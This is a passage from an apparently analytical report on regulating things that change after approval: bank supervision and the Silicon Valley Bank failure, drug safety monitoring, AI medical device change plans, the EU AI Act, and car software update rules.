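Supervisors usually start with a private finding. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary one a "matter requiring attention" and a more urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank must report on its progress, and examiners close the finding once they confirm that the bank has fixed the problem.

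If the bank does too little, supervisors can lower its ratings, which may restrict mergers and new activities. They can then ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, a normally private agreement. Next, they can issue formal orders, which are usually public, to stop a practice, fine the bank or remove its executives. As a last resort, the authority that issued the charter can close the bank and appoint the FDIC to pay depositors and sell what remains.

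Supervisors can delay any of these steps. After hundreds of American savings institutions failed in the 1980s, many long after they had run out of capital, Congress limited that discretion with a 1991 law introducing "prompt corrective action", which ties certain sanctions to a bank's capital. The table uses the simplest of several measures, capital as a share of total assets.

| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
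|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must file a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Supervisors must act further, for example by requiring new capital or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

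These triggers make it harder for a supervisor to put off a difficult decision, but they depend on capital figures that may be slow to reflect a bank's problems.

### Supervising models that keep changing

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate losses. They revise these models often, and supervisors cannot approve every revision. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC instead issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check their own models, which also gave examiners a standard for judging those checks.

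The guidance relied on "effective challenge". People who understood a model but had not built it were to look for its weaknesses, and they needed enough influence to get it changed. They examined the theory and data behind the model, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 4% did, the bank had to find out why. Banks also kept a list of all their models, reviewed each one periodically and validated material changes. They could change most models without prior permission.

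The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, and the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents they rescinded. The new version still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and models bought from other companies, but the agencies ask banks to fit their controls to their size, complexity and risks (RegReport, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

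The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as one that only scores loan applications. Bank supervisors have 15 years of experience with models that change, but their current guidance leaves out the kind of model that frontier developers build.

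### What this evidence can and cannot show

Airline inspectors and bank examiners collect much the same kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Airline | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Records of conduct | Maintenance, training and risk-analysis records | Loan files and board papers |
| Audits | Internal audits and FAA inspections | Internal audits and examinations |
| Incident data | Employee reports and accident investigations | Loan losses, fraud and breaches of risk limits |
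| Staff competence | Experience of the required managers | Fitness of directors and executives |
| Financial resources | Funds to operate without revenue | Capital and liquid assets |
| Repair of earlier faults | Checks on whether risk controls work | Closure of supervisory findings |

With this evidence, a regulator can estimate how an organisation will behave from its past behaviour. The estimate is fairly reliable if the organisation keeps the same managers, does the same kind of work and stays about the same size, but less reliable if any of these changes quickly.

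None of this evidence proves that a particular new product is safe. An airline with perfect maintenance records would still have received the 737 MAX with its flawed software. Each aircraft would also have passed the check that it matches its type design, because the software was part of that design. A bank with years of good ratings can introduce a new kind of loan that its customers turn out to be unable to repay.

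Regulators partly make up for this by adding product tests to the licence. If a manufacturer fits an aircraft with a different type of engine, or makes a change that materially affects how the aircraft flies, an airline normally has to complete another 50 hours of proving tests for each kind of operation it plans. SR 11-7 similarly expected a bank to validate a new model before relying on it, however well its earlier models had performed.

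### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as its customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds at low interest rates. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. By the end of the year, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity had about $15 billion in unrecognised losses, almost as much as its shareholders' entire stake.

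On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a Federal Reserve Inspector General's review quoted by the research blog beSpacific.

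Supervisors had found problems before the closure. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings to the bank's parent group since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that was three times the average for similar banks.

Action came slowly, however:

- In the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no finding about them.
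- In late 2021, they issued six findings about the bank's preparations for sudden withdrawals. They still rated its liquidity as satisfactory.
- In May 2022, they criticised the board's oversight, risk management and internal audits.
- In August 2022, they rated the parent company deficient for governance and controls, and planned a memorandum of understanding. They had not issued it when the bank failed.
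- In November 2022, they issued a finding about the bank's interest-rate models and planned to lower the related rating. The bank failed before they did so.

The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. In April that year, it changed a model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller even though its bonds and deposits had not changed. Effective challenge should have stopped a change like this. The Federal Reserve later concluded in its review that the bank had little support for the new assumption.

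Prompt corrective action did not help either. The bank did not have to deduct most of its bond losses from its regulatory capital, so it still counted as well capitalised when customers began to leave.

### What reviewers and critics concluded

In an April 2023 review led by Barr, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure first on the bank's directors and managers, who failed to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did identify.

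In his review, Barr also criticised Congress's 2018 relaxation of the rules for medium-sized and large banks, and how the Federal Reserve implemented it. Stricter rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank but would probably have made it more resilient, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Barr said that a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had also made supervision less effective. Such a shift is much harder to document than a change in a capital rule, and the blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called conclusions like this the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous".

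The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, rejected the emphasis on deregulation. Its paper *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* accepted that the managers and supervisors had failed, but gave inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises as the third main cause. Higher rates certainly caused the bond losses, but they also hurt other banks, most of which survived, so rates alone cannot explain why this bank failed.

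The Federal Reserve Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors of large banks assess future risks as well as relevant financial indicators. The bank's profits and capital had looked good in 2021, but its growth and dependence on uninsured deposits should have worried anyone looking two years ahead.

Supervisory policy has since moved towards fewer findings. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal findings mainly to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. The next month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also changed its ratings for large bank holding companies, so that a company with one deficient rating out of three can still count as "well managed". Silicon Valley Bank's parent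 had one such rating in August 2022, for governance and controls, and would still have counted as well managed under the new rule.

The case gives some support to these changes, since examiners wrote dozens of findings but did not issue one on interest-rate risk, which mattered most, until November 2022. But the examiners had correctly criticised the board and its risk management ten months before the failure, when the bank still had time to raise capital or reduce its risk. A shorter list of findings would have helped only if supervisors had then acted faster on the ones that remained.

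## How does drug safety monitoring turn an approval into a continuing duty?

Bank supervisors examine a bank for as long as it operates. Drug regulators approve products, but they similarly require drug companies to keep collecting and analysing reports of harm from a medicine for as long as they sell it. This work is known as pharmacovigilance.

### What trials miss

A trial of 3,000 patients cannot rule out a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, and it is much more likely to miss a rarer one. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 0.0001)^3000, or about 74%. The chance of seeing two or more, which researchers would find harder to dismiss as chance, is below 4%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people, ten times the usual maximum for a Phase 3 trial.

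Trials can also end too soon. Most involve fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *One in Three Drugs Found to Pose Safety Risks Post FDA Approval*. A trial that short would miss a harm that takes 18 months to appear, however common the harm was.

### One report's path through the European system

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many of the medicines sold in the European Union. Its monitoring guidelines apply to companies, national regulators and the agency itself, according to EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*.

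The company's duties begin before the drug goes on sale. It must appoint a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", who lives and works in the EU, oversees the safety of all the company's medicines there and answers regulators at any hour. It must also keep a master file describing its monitoring system, including who does the work, which contractors and databases they use and what the company's audits have found. It must supply this file within seven days if a regulator asks for it. Its application for a new drug includes a risk-management plan, which lists the known and suspected risks, the gaps in the evidence (such as effects in pregnancy) and what the company will do about each.

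Suppose that a doctor in Lisbon later suspects the drug of causing a patient's liver failure, and tells the company.

1. The company records the case and sends it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. It has 15 days because the reaction is serious. For a reaction that was not serious, it would have 90.
2. Regulators search the database for patterns, and the company analyses the reports it holds.
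3. The company includes the case in its next periodic safety report, which reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. These reports normally fall due every six months for the drug's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that.
4. If the evidence points to a new risk, the company updates its risk-management plan and applies to change the label. Regulators can also demand a study, restrict the drug's use or suspend its approval.
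5. Inspectors visit the company and check whether its staff work as the master file describes. They might pick out the Lisbon case and compare the date it arrived with the date the company sent it on.

The approval covers one drug, but most of these duties concern how the company works. In the terms of the first section, EU law has attached part of an operating licence to a product approval. A single master file can cover every medicine the company sells. If inspectors find that staff left reports unread for months, the company is at fault even if the drug is as safe as described on its label. A company that sells the rights to a drug can transfer the approval too, but the buyer needs its own working monitoring system.

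These rules took effect on 2 July 2012, according to GaBI Online's *EMA finalises pharmacovigilance guidance* (2012). A wider reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

### Finding a signal among the reports

Large databases receive too many reports for experts to study each one closely, so regulators use statistics to decide what to investigate first. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs. The invented figures below show how it works.

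| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = [20/1,000] / [500/100,000] = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the reports about Drug X as of the reports about other drugs, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of such methods, gives the usual screening criteria: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 41, so Drug X meets all three criteria.

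That result justifies a closer look, but it does not prove the drug causes liver failure. Doctors may prescribe Drug X mainly to people whose livers are already failing. A newspaper story about the drug may have prompted doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. Some harmless drugs will also cross the thresholds by chance, because a large database contains many thousands of drug-reaction pairs.

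The ratio can change even when Drug X's effect on the liver does not. If doctors grew used to Drug X's milder side effects and stopped reporting them, *b* might fall from 980 to 480, and the PRR would double to 8. If the database received 1,000 extra reports of liver failure for another drug, the original PRR of 4 would fall to about 1.3, and Drug X would no longer meet the criteria.

Regulators also have to decide how sensitive the screening should be. Low thresholds produce more signals than staff can investigate, while high ones can delay or prevent the discovery of a real harm, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers raising the minimum number of reports to raising the minimum ratio, because a drug that increases a risk only modestly may never produce a high ratio.

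Once a drug-reaction pair passes the screen, experts read the reports. They check whether the label already mentions the reaction, whether the patient fell ill before or after taking the drug, and whether something else could explain the illness. According to the review of these methods, the statistics alone rarely support a regulatory decision.

### Missing reports and missing patients

Most reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The median was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. These estimates are old, but García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues still describe under-reporting as a major limitation of voluntary systems in *Factors Associated with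 Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

If 94% of cases were missing, the 20 reports about Drug X would represent about 330 patients. In the middle half of the studies, the share of missing cases ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean about 110 to 1,000 patients.

Under-reporting can create a false signal or hide a real one in the PRR because doctors report some drugs and reactions much more readily than others. If they failed to report the same share of every reaction to every drug, that share would cancel out of the formula.

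The reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. A PRR of 4 could come from 20 cases among 2,000 patients, which would be alarming, or from 20 among two million, which might be acceptable for a useful medicine. Companies must include an estimate of this number in their periodic safety reports, and sales figures help them make it. But to measure a risk properly, researchers usually need a trial or a large set of health records that includes the patients who came to no harm.

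### What monitoring has found

Despite these gaps, regulators learn a great deal after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had faced at least one new safety action. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 public safety notices and three withdrawals. For half of the affected drugs, the first action came more than 4.2 years after approval.

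Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and doctors could go on prescribing most of the other affected drugs with better information. The later safety actions therefore do not show that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of new drugs. The rate of these actions was nearly twice as high for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, which supports Daniel Carpenter's disputed finding about rushed decisions. It was more than twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit.

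Regulators with similar evidence may also respond differently. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 185 medicines approved in the EU over the same decade. By April 2013, the French regulator had issued safety warnings for 50 of them and the Spanish regulator for 21.

The best-known withdrawal of the period was of an older drug, Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which the FDA approved in 1999. It worked about as well as ibuprofen and irritated the stomach less. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems among patients on Vioxx than among those on another painkiller, naproxen. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the other group's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether they were right.

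Vioxx's label gained a warning in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale. The evidence that led to its withdrawal came from a trial testing whether it affected growths in the colon. The trial gave 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Among those who had taken Vioxx for 18 months, the risk of a heart attack or stroke was 15 per 1,000, about twice the risk on placebo, according to Science News' *COX-2 inhibitor pulled off market*. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

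Voluntary reports are poorly suited to finding a harm like this one. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller, whereas sudden liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old stands out. Yet a small increase in a common illness can hurt far more people than a rare reaction does. At the rates in the colon trial, a million people taking Vioxx for as long as the trial's patients did would have suffered several thousand extra heart attacks and strokes.

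### Studies that companies must finish after approval

In 2007, three years after the Vioxx withdrawal, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. Until then, the agency could require a study after approval only in a few situations, such as after accelerated approval or when studies in children had been postponed. It can now also require one to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of a serious risk or look for unexpected risks. The company must keep to a timetable and report its progress every year, and it breaks the law if it falls behind without good cause.

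Such requirements soon became routine. Of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Companies have been slow to finish the required studies. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counted 1,636 unfinished on 30 September 2024, with 489 (30%) of them off schedule. These included 218 safety studies required under the 2007 power. Of the 316 studies that the agency had required in the 2018 financial year, companies had completed 112 to its satisfaction and were late with 75. The FDA had released them from another 64, and most of the rest were on schedule.

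A study can be late without the company having neglected it. The FDA measures delay against the original timetable even if it has since agreed that the company needs more time, and patients may be reluctant to join a trial of a drug that they can already get from their doctor. But some delays are very long. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* found that 34 of the studies already open in September 2007 were still open in late 2024. Companies have little financial reason to hurry, since the drug earns money whether or not the study is finished, and the results might reduce sales.

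It is unclear how much the 2007 law has sped up the discovery of harms. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) compared 560 drugs approved before and after the law took effect and found no statistically significant difference in the time to a drug's first safety action. Their estimate was very imprecise, though, and was compatible with anything from 15% of the earlier time to slightly more time than before. Among drugs that had an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but this comparison leaves out every drug whose problems took longer to emerge.

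### What the method takes for granted

Pharmacovigilance depends on the product staying much the same. Analysts can combine reports from Lisbon in March and Helsinki in November because both patients took the same compound. Most routine screening assumes that the link between a drug and a side effect stays constant over time, as EMA acknowledges, although a manufacturing fault or a new pattern of abuse can suddenly make a drug more dangerous. The agency suggests also watching for sudden increases in the number of reports, but notes that researchers have done little to test how well this works. Reports may also increase because more people have started taking the drug.

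Safety monitoring also depends on knowing what the patient took. A medicine's packet carries its name and batch number, and the doctor usually has a record of the prescription. But a person who gets bad advice from an AI service may not know which version of the model produced it.

Finally, each report describes harm to one patient who took the drug, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Heavy use of an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria that infect people who have never taken it, and their doctors would have no reason to report the drug. Similarly, the victims of a cyberattack planned with the help of an AI model may never have used the model and might not find out that the attacker had.

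## How have regulators dealt with medical and driving software that changes after approval?

Regulators of medical devices and cars have had to decide which software updates need new approval. A drug company rarely changes a medicine that is already on sale, but a software company may want to improve its product every month and can often install the new version over the internet.

### How AI medical devices reach the market

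In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes three main routes to the market. The counts in the table come from IntuitionLabs, which tabulated the FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

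| Route | When a maker uses it | AI devices on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | 21 (1.3%) |

The 510(k) route, named after a section of US device law, requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. For example, a company could compare its software for detecting bleeding in brain scans with a rival's program that does the same job. The maker often doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The FDA calls the result a clearance, but it is still a product approval.

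Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that similarity is the wrong test for AI. A machine-learning model is a set of statistical relationships learned from data, so two models with the same purpose may have learned from different patients and may fail on different scans. Kim would move medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or to a new centre of its own. The criticism of the similarity test is persuasive, but Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, because makers of AI devices may still have to submit evidence of their software's accuracy.

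The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Without a comparison with other kinds of device, we can't tell how much the 510(k) route contributed to these recalls.

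The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, whichever route the maker takes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs another submission, so makers tend to lock their models once they are on sale, even though more data could improve them.

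### Pre-Cert: assessing the company first

In July 2017, the FDA began a pilot called "Pre-Cert", short for precertification. Under this approach, the agency would assess a software company first and then review each of its products more lightly. The company would have to keep monitoring how its products performed in use. In effect, the FDA wanted to introduce an operating licence and rely less on product approval.

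Nine companies took part in FDA's precertification pilot. FDA staff visited them or met them online, and looked at how they designed, tested and updated their software. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency identified 250 possible measures of a company's performance and sorted them into nine categories. These included complaints, defects and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version. The staff learned more from such measures than from reading the companies' written procedures alone.

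The agency also replaced some of the usual software documents in old applications with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with just a statement that the company had passed, or with the full appraisal report. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not put the scheme into practice under existing law. It had run into four obstacles:

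- The agency could formally use the new approach only for devices on the De Novo route, and the nine companies had few of these.
- A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, with rules for everything in it. Any special rules written for a pilot company's product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies that nobody had appraised.
- The FDA could not demand information that the law did not already require. The companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
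- A federal agency needs the White House budget office's approval to collect identical information from ten or more people or companies, which is why the pilot stopped at nine.

Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that at least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the necessary authority, and felt vindicated.

Congress could remove all four obstacles, but the pilot also showed that, as with airlines and banks, a company's good procedures did not prove that a particular product was safe. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were particularly valuable for new and higher-risk products. The agency had not yet worked out how to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough.

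The pilot also did not establish how well an appraisal predicts the safety of a company's products. The FDA assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software. Its first appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The nine companies that volunteered were too few to represent the industry, and companies with poor procedures had little reason to volunteer. The FDA still saw promise in appraising companies at every level of risk, as long as reviewers kept examining each product's clinical data and security.

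### Approving changes before they happen

In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress passed a law that addressed changes to individual products rather than the certification of companies. The law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can later make any change described in the plan without a new application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

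- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for the same three things.

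One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a model that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. It looks for misplaced tubes and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the percentages blank, so the figures below are invented.

1. **Permitted retraining.** The maker may retrain the model on new X-rays to raise its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it detects, from 85% to 90%. It may also make the software work with more X-ray machines.
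2. **Test set.** The maker tests the new version on images that the model never saw in training. These should generally come from several hospitals other than the ones that supplied the training images, because a model can do well on familiar scanners and badly elsewhere.
3. **Pass mark.** Suppose the test set includes 400 misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%. The model would then have to find at least 372 of them, or 93%. If it found only 365, its true sensitivity could easily be below 90%.
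4. **Release.** If the model passes, the maker updates the label, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version. The FDA does not review it again.
5. **A change outside the plan.** The maker uses the same images to teach the model to recognise a collapsed lung, and it does so just as accurately. The plan did not mention collapsed lungs, so the maker needs a new submission.

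A real plan should also limit false alarms, since a model that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube.

The maker has to follow the agreed method as well as reach the agreed result. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the retraining, but the company needs a new submission because it has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Without this rule, a company whose model failed the agreed test could look for an easier one.

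A good plan must also prevent a slow decline over many updates. If each version could be two percentage points less accurate than the one before, accuracy might fall by 20 points over ten updates without any update failing its test. In the FDA's example of software that monitors intensive-care patients, the maker compares every new version with the original device. Similarly, a rival that uses a device as its 510(k) predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

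### A real update to a lung-scan model

Fibresolve, from the company IMVARIA, reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested an update made under that plan. Several of them work for IMVARIA.

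The original model used only the scan. Version 2 added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of that information is missing, the software uses the original model.

The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. To pass, version 2 had to exceed the original thresholds of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly clears). The plan also required evidence that neither measure had fallen by ten percentage points or more.

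| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but it identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, only three more than version 1. The confidence intervals don't rule out that it is slightly worse. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. The plan mainly protected patients from a large drop in accuracy, and an update that made no difference could also have passed.

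Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the company cannot reuse those patients' scans indefinitely. Each time developers see a model's results on the same scans, they learn a little about what does well on them. After enough updates, the score might rise only because the model has become better suited to these 300 people.

### Why so few devices have a change plan

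Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. They thought makers might be missing an opportunity to improve their devices, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Experienced and inexperienced makers had both obtained plans, so the researchers suspected that something other than inexperience was putting companies off. One possible reason is that a maker must predict its updates before it has seen how the first version performs.

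*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a different count, reporting plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Part of the difference may come from poor public records. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, covers 34 radiology devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match its own summary. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so plans seem to be becoming more common, though from a low base.

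The public summaries also leave out much of what an outsider would need to check a plan. In the same preprint, the summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness. None described continuous performance monitoring, or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the model. The confidential plans may contain these details, but hospitals cannot see them.

Monitoring matters because a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating older patients, and its images then no longer resemble the training data. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot detect this gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. A radiologist is also unlikely to notice that a model that used to miss 10 tumours in 100 now misses 13.

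In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to go further and exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. A maker would qualify if it already had clearance for a device in a similar category and a robust plan for monitoring its products (Serebrov, 2026, *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*). The petition covered four types of software, including programs that help diagnose suspected cancers (AuntMinnie, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). Like Pre-Cert, it would have let a company rely on its record instead of evidence about its next product.

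The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small improvements to old ones. A company might win clearance for one model and then sell another with a different architecture and training data. The FDA refused the petition in April 2026. It cited the risk of false results, differences in device performance and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

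The FDA may be more flexible about generative AI, whose answers vary and whose possible uses are much harder to list in advance. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). One option, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would have to improve a great deal for this to work, because four months earlier the FDA had given weak monitoring as a reason to keep premarket review.

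### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach in its rules for high-risk systems, which cover much medical software (separate rules apply to general-purpose models). Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A change does not count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

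The Act gives makers much less guidance than the FDA does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the list of future changes must be, so one maker might write "periodic retraining on new data" while another might name the data, the test and the pass mark. EU medical device law also has its own rules on changes, and none of its concepts corresponds exactly to the Act's "substantial modification". Makers therefore have to satisfy two sets of rules that may treat the same change differently.

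The exemption in Article 43(4) applies to systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. It is unclear whether this includes a locked model that engineers retrain by hand once a year. The FDA's guidance expressly covers manual and automatic updates. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) attributes part of the difference to the US leaving AI to each sector's agency, while the EU has one AI law for many sectors.

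### Certifying how a carmaker updates its cars

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker must first get type approval from a public authority. Since 2021, two UN regulations have required the authority to check the company as well as the vehicle. Before approving a vehicle type, it must certify the carmaker's management system for cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155 and for software updates under UN Regulation 156. Each certificate lasts at most three years.

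Suppose a carmaker wants to send new braking software to cars that it has already sold. Under Regulation 156, it has to have a process for each of these steps:

1. It identifies the cars that will receive the update and checks that the software works with their other parts.
2. It assesses whether the update affects safety or anything covered by the type approval.
3. If the update changes the approved characteristics of the brakes, the company goes back to the authority for an extension or a new approval. If not, it can go ahead and keep a record.
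4. It protects the update against tampering and tells the owner about it. If the installation fails, the car must be able to restore the old version or reach a safe state.

Type-approved systems can also have a software identification number, which an inspector can read from the car to find out which approved software should be installed.

Regulation 155 similarly requires a carmaker to look for new cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life, respond to attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. If the authority withdraws the company's certificate or lets it expire, the company may also lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan, an older design, in the EU in 2024 because the car did not meet the cybersecurity requirements.

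Together, the two permissions let small updates go out quickly while the authority keeps control of large ones. This depends heavily on the second step, in which the carmaker, like an airline, judges its own changes. Boeing had a similar task when it expanded MCAS in 2016, and it did not update its preliminary safety assessment.

### Separate permissions for the self-driving car and its operator

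Software that helps a driver brake is easier to regulate than software that replaces the driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the second kind by dividing responsibility between two organisations.

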